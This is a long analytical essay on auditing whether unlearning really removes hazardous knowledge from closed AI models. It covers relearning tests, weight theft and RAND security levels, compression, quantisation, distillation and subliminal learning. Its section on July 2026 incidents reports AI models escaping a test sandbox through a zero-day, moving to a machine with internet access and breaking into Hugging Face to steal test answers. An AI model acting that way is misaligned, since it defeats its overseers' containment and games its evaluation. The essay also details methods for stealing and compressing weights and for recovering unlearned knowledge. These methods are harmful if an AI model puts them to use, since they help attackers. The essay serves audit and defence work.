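With six learning rates and six passes, this requires 12 training runs and produces 72 sets of answers. The auditor never handles the weights and needs to take away only scores and logs. A developer worried that log-probabilities could reveal details of the model's design can withhold them, because measuring accuracy on multiple-choice questions requires only the answers. Attacks on internal activity would need an interface that lets the auditor submit code to run on the developer's machines.

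The auditor also needs to know that the attack works, since a badly chosen learning rate can make hidden knowledge look removed. To check this, the developer could prepare a model with facts that are deliberately hidden but known to remain in the weights, like Deeb and Roger's model with hidden birthdays. The auditor could then run the same training on it. If the facts don't come back, the attack is too weak for a clean result on the real model to be evidence that its knowledge was removed.

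Running the test on the developer's machines requires some trust, because a dishonest developer could load a different model or train with weaker settings than the auditor asked for. The auditor can make this harder by choosing some of the settings at the last minute and by comparing the loaded model's answers with the public service's, with the same filters applied to both. An auditor working on site could also watch the jobs run. These checks would catch mistakes and crude substitutions, but ruling out a determined deception would take something like AAL-4, which does not exist yet.

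If the attack succeeds, the test also leaves the developer with a model that has recovered its hazardous knowledge and may have no filters in front of it. Having more people work near the weights adds to the risk of theft. The auditor and the developer therefore need to agree before the first run on who may query the trained copies, and the auditor should later confirm that the developer has deleted them.

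## Stolen and leaked weights

The argument's fourth premise is that attackers' access will not widen while people rely on the certificate, but theft of the weights would widen it immediately. An API-only audit might correctly find that customers can recover almost nothing, and a year later a criminal group or an intelligence service could be training the same model on its own computers.

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the provider's screening, monitoring and renewed unlearning, can train the model for as long as they can pay for it, and has a copy that nobody can take back. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, developers can fix jailbreaks of a closed model as people discover them, but have very little control over how people use an open one. A thief has the same freedom as the user of an open model. Unlearning would barely slow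 the thief down if it resembled the methods that Che and colleagues undid within 16 training steps.

A thief also avoids most of the cost of building a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4. Misusing stolen weights takes only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. The RAND report puts the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and a thief might infer the architecture from how the weights are arranged.

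### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in. Attackers have already used most of these against real systems of other kinds. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then defined a security level (SL) for each class:

| Level | Attacks it should probably stop | Typical attackers |
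|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
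| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

Each level includes all the measures of lower levels. At SL3, authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the organisation needs two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers. SL5 requires eight, and all weights except the copies that serve customers must stay on a network with no connection to the outside world.

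In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that had made the theft a priority.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme to reach SL5, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls intended to provide that level of protection by 2028 or 2029. The standard's first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan those years ahead. Even if the work stays on schedule, a three-year certificate issued in December 2026 would run without that protection for at least its first year and perhaps its whole term.

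### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about their defences

According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic aims to protect its weights against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The company acknowledges that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that can combine several zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker). It adds that no leading developer currently meets the higher standard of stopping these attackers. In RAND's terms, Anthropic's goal is roughly SL3, excluding protection against the most capable insiders.

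Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic withholds caveats about six of them from the public version and does not identify which six, so an outside reader cannot tell how well the controls work in practice.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, partly because its own restrictions make theft more attractive. When a company checks its customers more carefully and makes its models' outputs harder to copy, people who want to use a model without safeguards have fewer alternatives to stealing it. The controls that make an API-only audit look sufficient, by limiting what customers can do, may therefore also make theft more likely. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

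OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes similar measures for unreleased weights: encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs, staff screening and tests by outside assessors. It does not specify which attackers these measures should stop, so a regulator who wanted evidence, as the EDPB recommends, that outsiders are unlikely to reach the weights could not learn from it who could still reach them.

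### Known leaks and the incidents of July 2026

RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted a copy that anyone could download. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked too. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had posted a compressed version of an older model. Both leaks apparently began with copies the developers had shared, so stronger security on the developers' own machines would not have prevented them.

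There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's closed weights in 2025 or 2026. The nearest case may be one that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, which gave them access to models including Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview remained accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says that nobody reached the weights.

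The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none took place. Nevo and colleagues note that most intrusions by the best-resourced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. National security experts also told them that victims and governments never disclose the great majority of state attacks.

People can also gain wider access to a model without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. But an audit through the public service during those 11 months would have tested a safer system than the one the contractors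 used, because the public service had the filters on.

The July 2026 incidents raised the possibility that a model could carry out much of a theft itself. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment whose only outside connection was a server that fetched software packages (OpenAI, 2026). The models exploited a zero-day vulnerability in the server's software, gained further privileges and moved between machines in OpenAI's research environment until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to the Center for AI Safety, the models were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised.

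OpenAI's account, last updated on 29 July, does not mention any exposure of weights. It also does not cover the events of 19 July, when agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and, according to the company, retrieved private grading code. Neither incident is known to have exposed weights, but OpenAI does not appear to have publicly ruled this out for either. The models were trying to get a better score, and nothing suggests that they aimed to copy themselves. Still, someone stealing weights would need to do several of the same things, such as escaping a restricted environment and moving undetected to a machine that can send data out.

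After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, an internal prototype, and removed researchers' access to it. OpenAI's framework already promised to encrypt unreleased weights, so it is unclear what the new encryption added. In August OpenAI described raising security across its research environments, at great cost and with delays to its research. It had also paused some use of its most advanced models in research clusters, including runs that could execute code.

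### Copies that other organisations hold

A closed model usually exists in more than one place. Cloud companies sell access to other developers' models from their own data centres, and some customers run a model on their own premises. RAND treats customers' premises as a separate environment to protect and lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways thieves get round good security. A developer that reaches SL4 in its own buildings could still have its weights stolen from a partner's building at SL2.

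Anthropic also says in its August report that new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity. OpenAI is partnering with other countries to build infrastructure, and promises hardware-backed protection wherever it deploys its models. Developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers, including laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

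Confidential computing may be the most promising protection for these copies. It uses special hardware to keep the weights encrypted in memory even while the model runs, so the owner of the building physically holds the machine but cannot easily read what is on it. The experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed strongly supported this approach, though it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

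A provider that wants to assume nobody will steal the weights should tell the auditor where every copy is and how well the least secure copy is protected. The auditor could check this without access to the weights.

### Which version the thief takes

Unlearning changes a finished model, so at some point the developer has both a version with the knowledge and a version without it. If a thief takes the checkpoint, or saved copy, from before unlearning, the quality of the unlearning makes no difference. A weight-level audit of the released version, however harsh, does not cover this case.

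| What the thief takes | What protects the forgotten knowledge |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint from before unlearning | Nothing in the weights |
| The released version | The unlearning, as far as it survives further training |
| A compressed copy of the released version | The unlearning, if it also survives compression |

Developers have good reasons to keep the original model, from before unlearning. If a provider lets customers fine-tune the original and restores the unlearning afterwards, as in McKinney and colleagues' method, its fine-tuning service needs access to the original. Deleting the original would also make a relearning audit like Deeb and Roger's harder to run or repeat.

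If no service depends on the original, though, it should be easier to protect than the released version. Nevo and colleagues observe that models are hard to isolate because customers expect to reach them online at any time. An archived checkpoint doesn't have to be available to customers, so the developer could encrypt it, store it on a disconnected machine and require several people to open it, much as SL5 requires for weights that are not serving customers. A certificate meant to cover theft should state whether the developer has done this or has deleted the original.

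Two versions of a model can also have the same weights. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking ability, while it sells Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the two have identical weights, but Fable 5 has filters that block more requests. Someone who stole the public model's weights would therefore have the restricted model.

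### Smaller copies are easier to steal

Large models take up terabytes, and it is hard to send that much data out of a building unnoticed. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) investigated how much a thief could compress the weights before sending them. Companies that compress models need the result to run quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training.

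Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model. They reduced each weight from the usual 16 bits to an average of 1.15 bits, then retrained the model on a billion tokens of ordinary text and instructions. The retrained model scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model with random starting weights scored 25.6% after the same retraining, about the level of guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights.

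They conclude that thieves could compress weights 16-fold to 100-fold with little loss, cutting the time a theft takes from months to days. The lower figure has better support than the upper one. They infer the higher figures largely from how closely compressed weights match the originals in a 70-billion-weight Llama model, which they did not fully test. Compressing a 7-billion-weight Qwen model only about sevenfold, with much less retraining, lowered its score from 70.5% to 61.2%.

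The advantage of stealing weights faster depends on how well the developer monitors its systems. If the developer has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the chance that it notices nothing in *T* days is (1 − *p*)ᵀ, as with repeated attempts on a service.

If stealing a model's weights would take 96 days, 32-fold compression would shorten the theft to three. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day, which gives the thief a 91% chance of success without compression and 99.7% with it. If better monitoring raised the daily chance of detection to 2%, compression would increase the thief's chance of success from 14% to 94%. Compression therefore does the most damage to developers who rely on having time to notice an intrusion, and OpenAI took several days to notice its own escaped models.

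These calculations assume that the thief has already done the hardest part, which is breaking into a server and reading unencrypted weights. They also leave out the chance that heavier activity would attract attention. Brown and colleagues recommend limiting how much data servers can send out. They also propose hiding a mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made, which would help investigators trace a theft but could not undo it.

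In Brown and colleagues' scenario, the thief takes the weights from a server that is answering customers, and so gets the released version. If the developer had unlearned something from that version, the thief's repairs might accidentally restore it, as training on Wikipedia text did in some of McKinney and colleagues' experiments. This is a guess, because Brown and colleagues did not try their method on an unlearned model.

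### Rounding the weights can bring knowledge back

Some compression can undo unlearning without any training. Quantisation saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values, such as 256 at 8 bits or 16 at 4 bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, fine-tuned models on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, made them unlearn part or all of that material, and then quantised them. Models unlearned with methods that also try to protect the rest of the model kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before quantisation, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

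These percentages compare an unlearned model with the original at the same precision, without subtracting the score of a model that was never taught the material. Zhang and colleagues also tested a model they trained without the novels, so we can calculate excess recovery. The table shows results for one method, which runs training backwards on the novels while keeping the model's predictions on other text close to the original's. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the model's words match the correct ones.

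| Model | Continuing passages, full precision | Continuing passages, 4-bit | Answering questions, full precision | Answering questions, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 34.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 |

After quantisation, the unlearned model continued passages from the novels almost as well as the original did, and 62 points better than the model never trained on them. On questions about plot and characters, its lead over that model was about 10 points. Quantisation clearly brought back the books' wording, but the evidence that it brought back other knowledge of them is weaker than the 83% average suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues report higher full-precision scores, 23.8 and 25.1, for what appears to be the same unlearned model. Those scores would make the rise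 smaller but would not change the 4-bit results.

The cause is simple. With *N* bits, the gap between neighbouring values is

Δ = (largest weight, ignoring its sign) ÷ 2ᴺ⁻¹.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the largest weight is 200, so the gap between rounded values is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning raised another weight from 5 to 8. At 4 bits, both numbers round to 0 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to 4.7 and 7.8, so most of the change survives. A weight that moved from 12 to 13 would cross a rounding boundary at 4 bits and jump from 0 to 25. But if the weights are evenly spread, a change of 3 pushes only about 12% of them across a boundary.

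Developers make only small changes to the weights during unlearning because larger ones damage the rest of the model. The unlearned model is therefore nearly the same as the original once both are quantised, or rounded. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation and proposes a form of unlearning that accounts for quantisation.

Zhang and colleagues tried making larger changes to only the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten material. For the method in the table, this lowered the 4-bit model's score for continuing passages from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the score on material the model was supposed to keep from 51.3 to 35.5. They found the approach very sensitive to its settings, so a fix is possible but not yet dependable.

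Customers could encounter the same problem without any theft. According to Brown and colleagues, companies commonly serve models at a half or even a quarter of their original size, which for a 16-bit model means 8 or 4 bits per weight. If a provider unlearned a model at full precision and then rounded it to save money, ordinary prompts might recover the unlearned text. An API-only audit of the rounded model could catch this, while a weight-level audit that examined only the full-precision copy could miss it. A careful auditor would therefore test every precision at which the provider serves the model, as well as 4 bits in case a thief rounds the stolen weights. These tests take little compute because they involve no training. A provider that later changed the precision would need a new test.

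### Weighing a small chance of theft

Whether theft is too unlikely to justify going beyond an API-only audit depends on how long people rely on the certificate and how much harm a theft could do. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, the chance over three years is about 3% (1 − 0.99³). The expected harm is this chance multiplied by the chance that the thief recovers and uses the knowledge, and then by the harm that would follow.

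In an invented example, a successful misuse of some hazardous knowledge would do 1,000 units of harm, and someone who stole the weights would have a 10% chance of succeeding. With a 3% chance of theft over three years, theft adds about 3 units of expected harm (3% × 10% × 1,000). If customers have a 0.1% chance of causing the same harm through the API, they add 1 unit, so the API-only audit leaves out a risk three times as large as the one it measures. If a thief had only a 0.1% chance of succeeding, theft would add 0.03 units, and ignoring it would be reasonable.

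Nobody knows the annual chance of theft. RAND's experts rated how feasible each method of attack would be in a single operation, not how likely a theft is in a given year, and Nevo and colleagues warn that the risk is higher when many groups try. If five groups each had an independent 1% chance a year, the chance of at least one theft in three years would be about 14%. The harm can also continue after the certificate expires, because a stolen copy lasts indefinitely, though it becomes less valuable as better models appear.

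Perhaps the best objection is that a thief may have little chance to use the knowledge. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and openly informal essay, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not profit from selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the hardware and scale of a company like OpenAI. Buyers might also pay little if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. A state would be reluctant to publish stolen weights, since the developer could probably identify its own model and the diplomatic damage would be serious.

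These are good reasons to doubt that a thief would open a rival service, but misusing a model takes far less hardware. A group that wanted help with one weapon would need to run only one copy, and briefly fine-tuning it would cost much less than training it from scratch. The group would still need people who could set up a very large model and use its answers in a laboratory. Banerjee accepts that attackers could train away a model's safeguards for purposes such as bioterrorism, and that activists might publish stolen weights on principle, though he considers the second very unlikely. If someone did publish them, people who lacked the skill to steal the model could still use it.

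A second objection is that the attackers most able to steal weights have the least need for the knowledge that unlearning removes. A state that can defeat SL3 defences probably employs biologists with more expertise in pathogens than the model can supply. For hazardous biology, this considerably reduces the expected harm from theft by such a state if it keeps the weights to itself. The objection is weaker if the state passes the model to an ally or another thief steals it. It does not apply to a disgruntled employee, who may have access to the weights but no laboratory or biologists. If the certificate covers a private person's medical records or a company's trade secrets, even a powerful state may not already have them.

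## Copies trained on a model's outputs

A customer who can't get a closed model's weights can still try to copy its behaviour by sending it many prompts, saving the answers and training another model to imitate them. In this process, called distillation, the original model is the teacher and the copy is the student. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but outsiders also do it without permission.

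The customer holds the student's weights and can fine-tune it without the provider watching. The argument's second premise, that attackers can act only through the provider's service, is then only partly true, because the attacker uses the service to collect answers and does everything else elsewhere. This is a reason for the auditor to try relearning on the original model's weights only if a student inherits knowledge that its teacher has but that never appears in the teacher's outputs.

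### Recovering weights from answers

If customers could work out the weights from the answers, copying would be as dangerous as theft. So far they can recover very little. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer, the last, which turns a model's internal activity into a score for every entry in its vocabulary:

scores = W × internal activity,

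where W is the layer's table of weights. The activity consists of *h* numbers, and *h* is much smaller than the vocabulary. After a customer has collected more than *h* lists of scores from different prompts, every new list is a combination of earlier ones. The point where this starts to happen reveals *h*, and the lists together reveal W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. In a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, that layer would hold only about 2% of the weights. Someone with only the last layer can't run or retrain the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for extracting more.

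OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder, and later research has not recovered a working model this way either. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, report that most providers now reveal no more than the score of each word the model produces. From those scores and the response times, they estimated the shape of 32 open-weight models. Their estimates of *h* were off by 23% on average, and those of the number of layers and weights by about 53% for models with at least three billion weights. The attack needs more than 200 billion tokens and yields no weights.

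Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, proved that a customer could recover every weight of a toy model with a single attention head, the component that relates words to one another. With several heads, as large language models have, different weights can give exactly the same outputs, so a customer could not tell them apart with any number of queries. This is an obstacle because models with the same outputs can respond differently to further training, as Rosati and colleagues showed by rescaling weights.

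### Two models with the same answers

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's outputs reveal about what it can relearn. They trained small models from scratch so they knew exactly what each had learned. In the language experiment, they trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then treated Korean as the knowledge to forget. They trained a second model of the same design on only the English. In the arithmetic experiment, they trained one model with 300 million weights on all four operations and another of the same size on only addition and subtraction.

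They then trained two students to match the never-taught model's predictions, on the forbidden material as well as the rest:

- One student started as the model that knew Korean, or all four operations.
- The other started from random weights.

Both students ended up very close to the teacher. The one that had once known Korean now predicted Korean text about as badly as a model that had never seen any. This is the best result one could expect from unlearning through outputs, but developers normally couldn't get it, because they would need to copy a model that had never been taught the unwanted material.

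Lee and colleagues then trained both students and the teacher on the forbidden material for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates, tested the models every five steps and kept the attacker's best score at each point. The student that had once known the material relearned it much faster than the never-taught model, while the student that started from random weights was about as slow as the never-taught model.

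Every model faced the same attack, so the gap between a student's curve and the curve of the never-taught model is the excess recovery at each step. This gap was large for one student and close to zero for the other, although the two gave nearly the same answers before the attack. An auditor who questioned them through a service would probably have passed both. Their answers did not match perfectly, so an unusual prompt might have revealed a difference, but ordinary test scores would not have.

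In practice, the teacher would be a model that a developer has already put through an ordinary unlearning method. Lee and colleagues applied three such methods to models that knew the forbidden material: gradient difference, RMU, and one that trains the model to spread its guesses evenly. They then distilled each resulting model into a student with random starting weights. Every student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and some resisted it almost as well as a model trained without the material.

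The model treated with RMU was the weakest teacher and produced the weakest student. RMU left the arithmetic model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the method that evens out guesses. The RMU student was still an improvement, but a smaller one.

These results confirm that an auditor cannot draw conclusions about a model's weights from its answers, however closely they resemble those of a model that was never taught the suppressed knowledge. But if the concern is an outsider who trains a copy on the answers, a relearning test on the original's weights will probably overstate the danger, since a fresh copy tends not to acquire that knowledge.

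### What can pass through the answers

For facts, there is a mathematical reason to expect this. A student's weights depend on its starting weights, the prompts, the teacher's answers and chance. Suppose someone chose the starting weights without reference to the teacher or to some fact Y. Then, in the notation of Deeb and Roger's definition,

I(student's weights; Y) ≤ I(prompts and answers; Y).

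A student model cannot contain more information about a fact than the text it learned from contains. If, after unlearning, none of the original model's answers depend on someone's birthday, even indirectly, training a student on those answers will not recover it.

The limit is less reassuring when the teacher hides a fact imperfectly. A teacher that reveals a fact once in 1,000 answers will reveal it about 1,000 times in a million, and a student might learn it from those answers. The limit also does not cover a student whose starting weights already contain the fact or are related to the teacher's.

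Lee and colleagues trained their student models on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word, while customers usually see only the chosen word. An outsider's copy should therefore learn less from each answer, including less of anything suppressed in the teacher.

### Larger models

The experiments with completely fresh students used models far smaller than any commercial one. Training a large student from nothing costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

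(1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise,

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 the student is completely fresh. In the small models, more damage meant slower relearning and a more expensive repair. The strongest setting matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data for 60–80% of the computation.

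The largest test used Gemma 2 2B and the WMDP questions. With α at 0.25 and no added noise, the repaired model resisted relearning better than the unlearned one, but its general knowledge score fell from 55% to 49%. The score fell to 37% with α at 0.35 and to 25%, no better than guessing, with α at 0.6. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability.

Lee and colleagues attribute this result to the small amount of repair training. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion on which Google had trained the model. This is plausible, and a developer could afford to use more, but nobody has yet shown that a student model trained from scratch on a large commercial model's outputs fails to pick up its hidden knowledge.

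A provider that already plans to distil a smaller model for customers could use this result by applying unlearning to the teacher first and starting the student from random weights. The auditor should then try relearning on the student, because that is the model customers will use.

### Students that share the teacher's starting weights

A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can pick up more than the text appears to contain if both start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The student then tends to name cats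 when asked for its favourite animal.

A short calculation shows why shared weights matter. Let θ be the weights that both models started from and θ + Δ the teacher's weights after a small change. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's own change is

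Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or not at all, whatever the prompts are about. If the two models start from unrelated weights, the calculation no longer applies.

Early experiments mostly involved preferences, which would be of little concern to an auditor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (October 2026) showed that abilities can also pass to a student model. They taught a 35-billion-weight Qwen model to count letters in strings of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests, and removed anything about counting or spelling. Training a fresh copy of the original model on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. In an earlier version of the experiment, the student reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on the untaught model's answers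 stayed at 26.6%.

The student could already count letters a little. Dubiński and colleagues also tried a task that was completely new to it, predicting the outputs of a random mathematical function. The student learned only the format of the answers from ordinary text. It learned part of the function when it saw the teacher's 32 most likely next words, with their probabilities, at each point. Most closed services no longer give customers that much information.

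Shared starting weights make a large difference, although they are not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested preferences for animals in many pairs of small models. They counted the runs in which a student ended with a stronger preference than any control student:

| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median rise in those runs |
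|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

One run in the last group still produced a 61-point rise. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two larger models from different developers.

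Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small adapter, and that it usually disappeared when they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Tang and colleagues, however, got transfer while training all the weights of a small model.

None of these teachers had undergone unlearning, and they all showed the trait or ability when asked, which an unlearned model does not. If a change to the weights has no effect on the answers, JΔ is zero and the student gets no training signal from that change. This suggests that well-hidden knowledge would pass to the student only weakly, but that is a guess no experiment has tested yet.

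Most outsiders can't start from a closed model's weights. They could come close if the developer had built the model on an open-weight one, or if the provider sold fine-tuning of the same base model. Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for this. An auditor should ask where the closed model's starting weights came from and who else can train a model that started from them.

### Unauthorised copying in 2026

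In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

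Anthropic's later report gives much higher numbers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the report names at least seven Chinese laboratories and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek.

Other American developers have the same problem. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI reported in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that six companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The exact counts of exchanges come from Anthropic, which uses its reports to argue for export controls, a policy it has long supported. But the agencies' account makes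 it hard to doubt that copying happens on a very large scale.

Closing a company's accounts may not stop it from training on a model's outputs. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that a company can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. The provider would then see only ordinary customers.

Most of this copying seems to aim at commercially valuable skills. Anthropic's February statement lists reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. But Infobae reports that Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, found its defences too hard to get past, and turned to an older model.

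### Students that already know the material

The companies accused of copying appear to start from already trained models rather than random weights. Alibaba, for example, reportedly used Claude's reasoning to fine-tune its own Qwen models. Even 151 million exchanges would probably be too few to train a large model from scratch. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 150 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what Google used to train the small Gemma 2 2B.

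A copy like this differs from both of Lee and colleagues' student models. It doesn't share the teacher's starting weights, but it was trained on much of the public internet and may already have learned what the provider removed. If a Qwen model learned hazardous biology from its own training text, brief fine-tuning could bring out that knowledge after the copying, just as it could have before. A relearning test on the copy would then give a high score even if the closed model retained none of that knowledge.

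Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training an open model on a guarded model's permitted answers can increase its harmful capabilities, closing about 40% of the gap to an unrestricted leading model. A relearning test on the guarded model's weights would not measure this, because the increase appears only in the open model. The auditor needs to know how much the guarded model's answers add to what the open model could already do.

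### Relearning on the student

The test that fits this attacker is to train a student on the closed model's answers and then try relearning on the student. It could run as follows:

1. The auditor collects answers from the service, with its filters on, to a broad set of prompts that includes the forgotten subject and its neighbours.
2. The auditor trains a student on them, starting from an open-weight model that knows little about the forgotten material.
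3. The auditor trains identical students on answers to the same prompts from two other models: one never taught the material, and the original from before unlearning.
4. The auditor runs Deeb and Roger's test on all three students, with the same search over settings for each.

The result is the excess recovery through copying:

score of the unlearned model's student − score of the never-taught model's student,

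both after relearning. The original model's student shows whether the copying works at all. If even that student learns nothing about the subject, the auditor has used too few answers or trained too little, and a low score for the unlearned model's student means nothing.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Student trained on answers from | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
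| The original model | 48% | 55% |
| The unlearned model | 27% | 33% |
| A never-taught model | 26% | 31% |

The excess recovery through copying is 2 points, which would be hard to distinguish from zero even with 1,300 questions. Suppose training the unlearned model's own weights produced an excess of 35 points, as in the earlier invented example. That would be a good reason to refuse a certificate about the weights, or one that must hold even if the weights are stolen, but it would greatly overstate what someone could recover by training a copy on the model's answers.

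Without a never-taught model, the auditor could use answers from the student's own starting model, much as Dubiński and colleagues did for their control. The difference would then include any general improvement from a stronger teacher, so it would tend to overstate how much forgotten knowledge reached the student. The auditor should also repeat the test with the open-weight model that a real copier would most likely choose. If that model already knows the subject, all the students may score well, and the result would show the total danger more clearly than how much the closed model added to it.

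None of this requires access to the closed model's weights, but it does require far more answers than an ordinary account allows, and the provider has to supply the answers from the original model. Copying therefore justifies adding a test to an API-only audit, but does not by itself justify demanding a weight-level audit.

The auditor can't realistically collect 151 million exchanges, but it could train students on, say, 10,000, 100,000 and a million answers and see whether the excess grows. If the excess stays near zero while the original model's student keeps improving, more answers would probably not change the result much. If the excess is still rising at a million, the auditor should state on the certificate how many answers the test covered, and the provider would need to show that it can stop anyone from collecting many more.

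## Closed models whose weights will be published

When a provider publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them or train a copy on the model's answers. Everyone gets the access a thief would have had, including people who could never have broken into the provider's computers. Unlike an accidental leak, publication is planned, and the plan contradicts the argument's fourth premise, that attackers' access will not widen while people rely on the certificate.

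### From paid service to free download

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has done this at least twice. It began offering its Grok chatbot to paying users of the social network X in late 2023, and in March 2024 it published the weights of Grok-1, the model behind it. Grok 2 came out as a service in August 2024 and its weights followed a year later, when Musk said that Grok 3's would be public in about six months. The Chinese company Baidu gave even clearer notice. In February 2025 it announced that it would publish ERNIE 4.5 from 30 June. It launched the model as a service in March and kept to the date.

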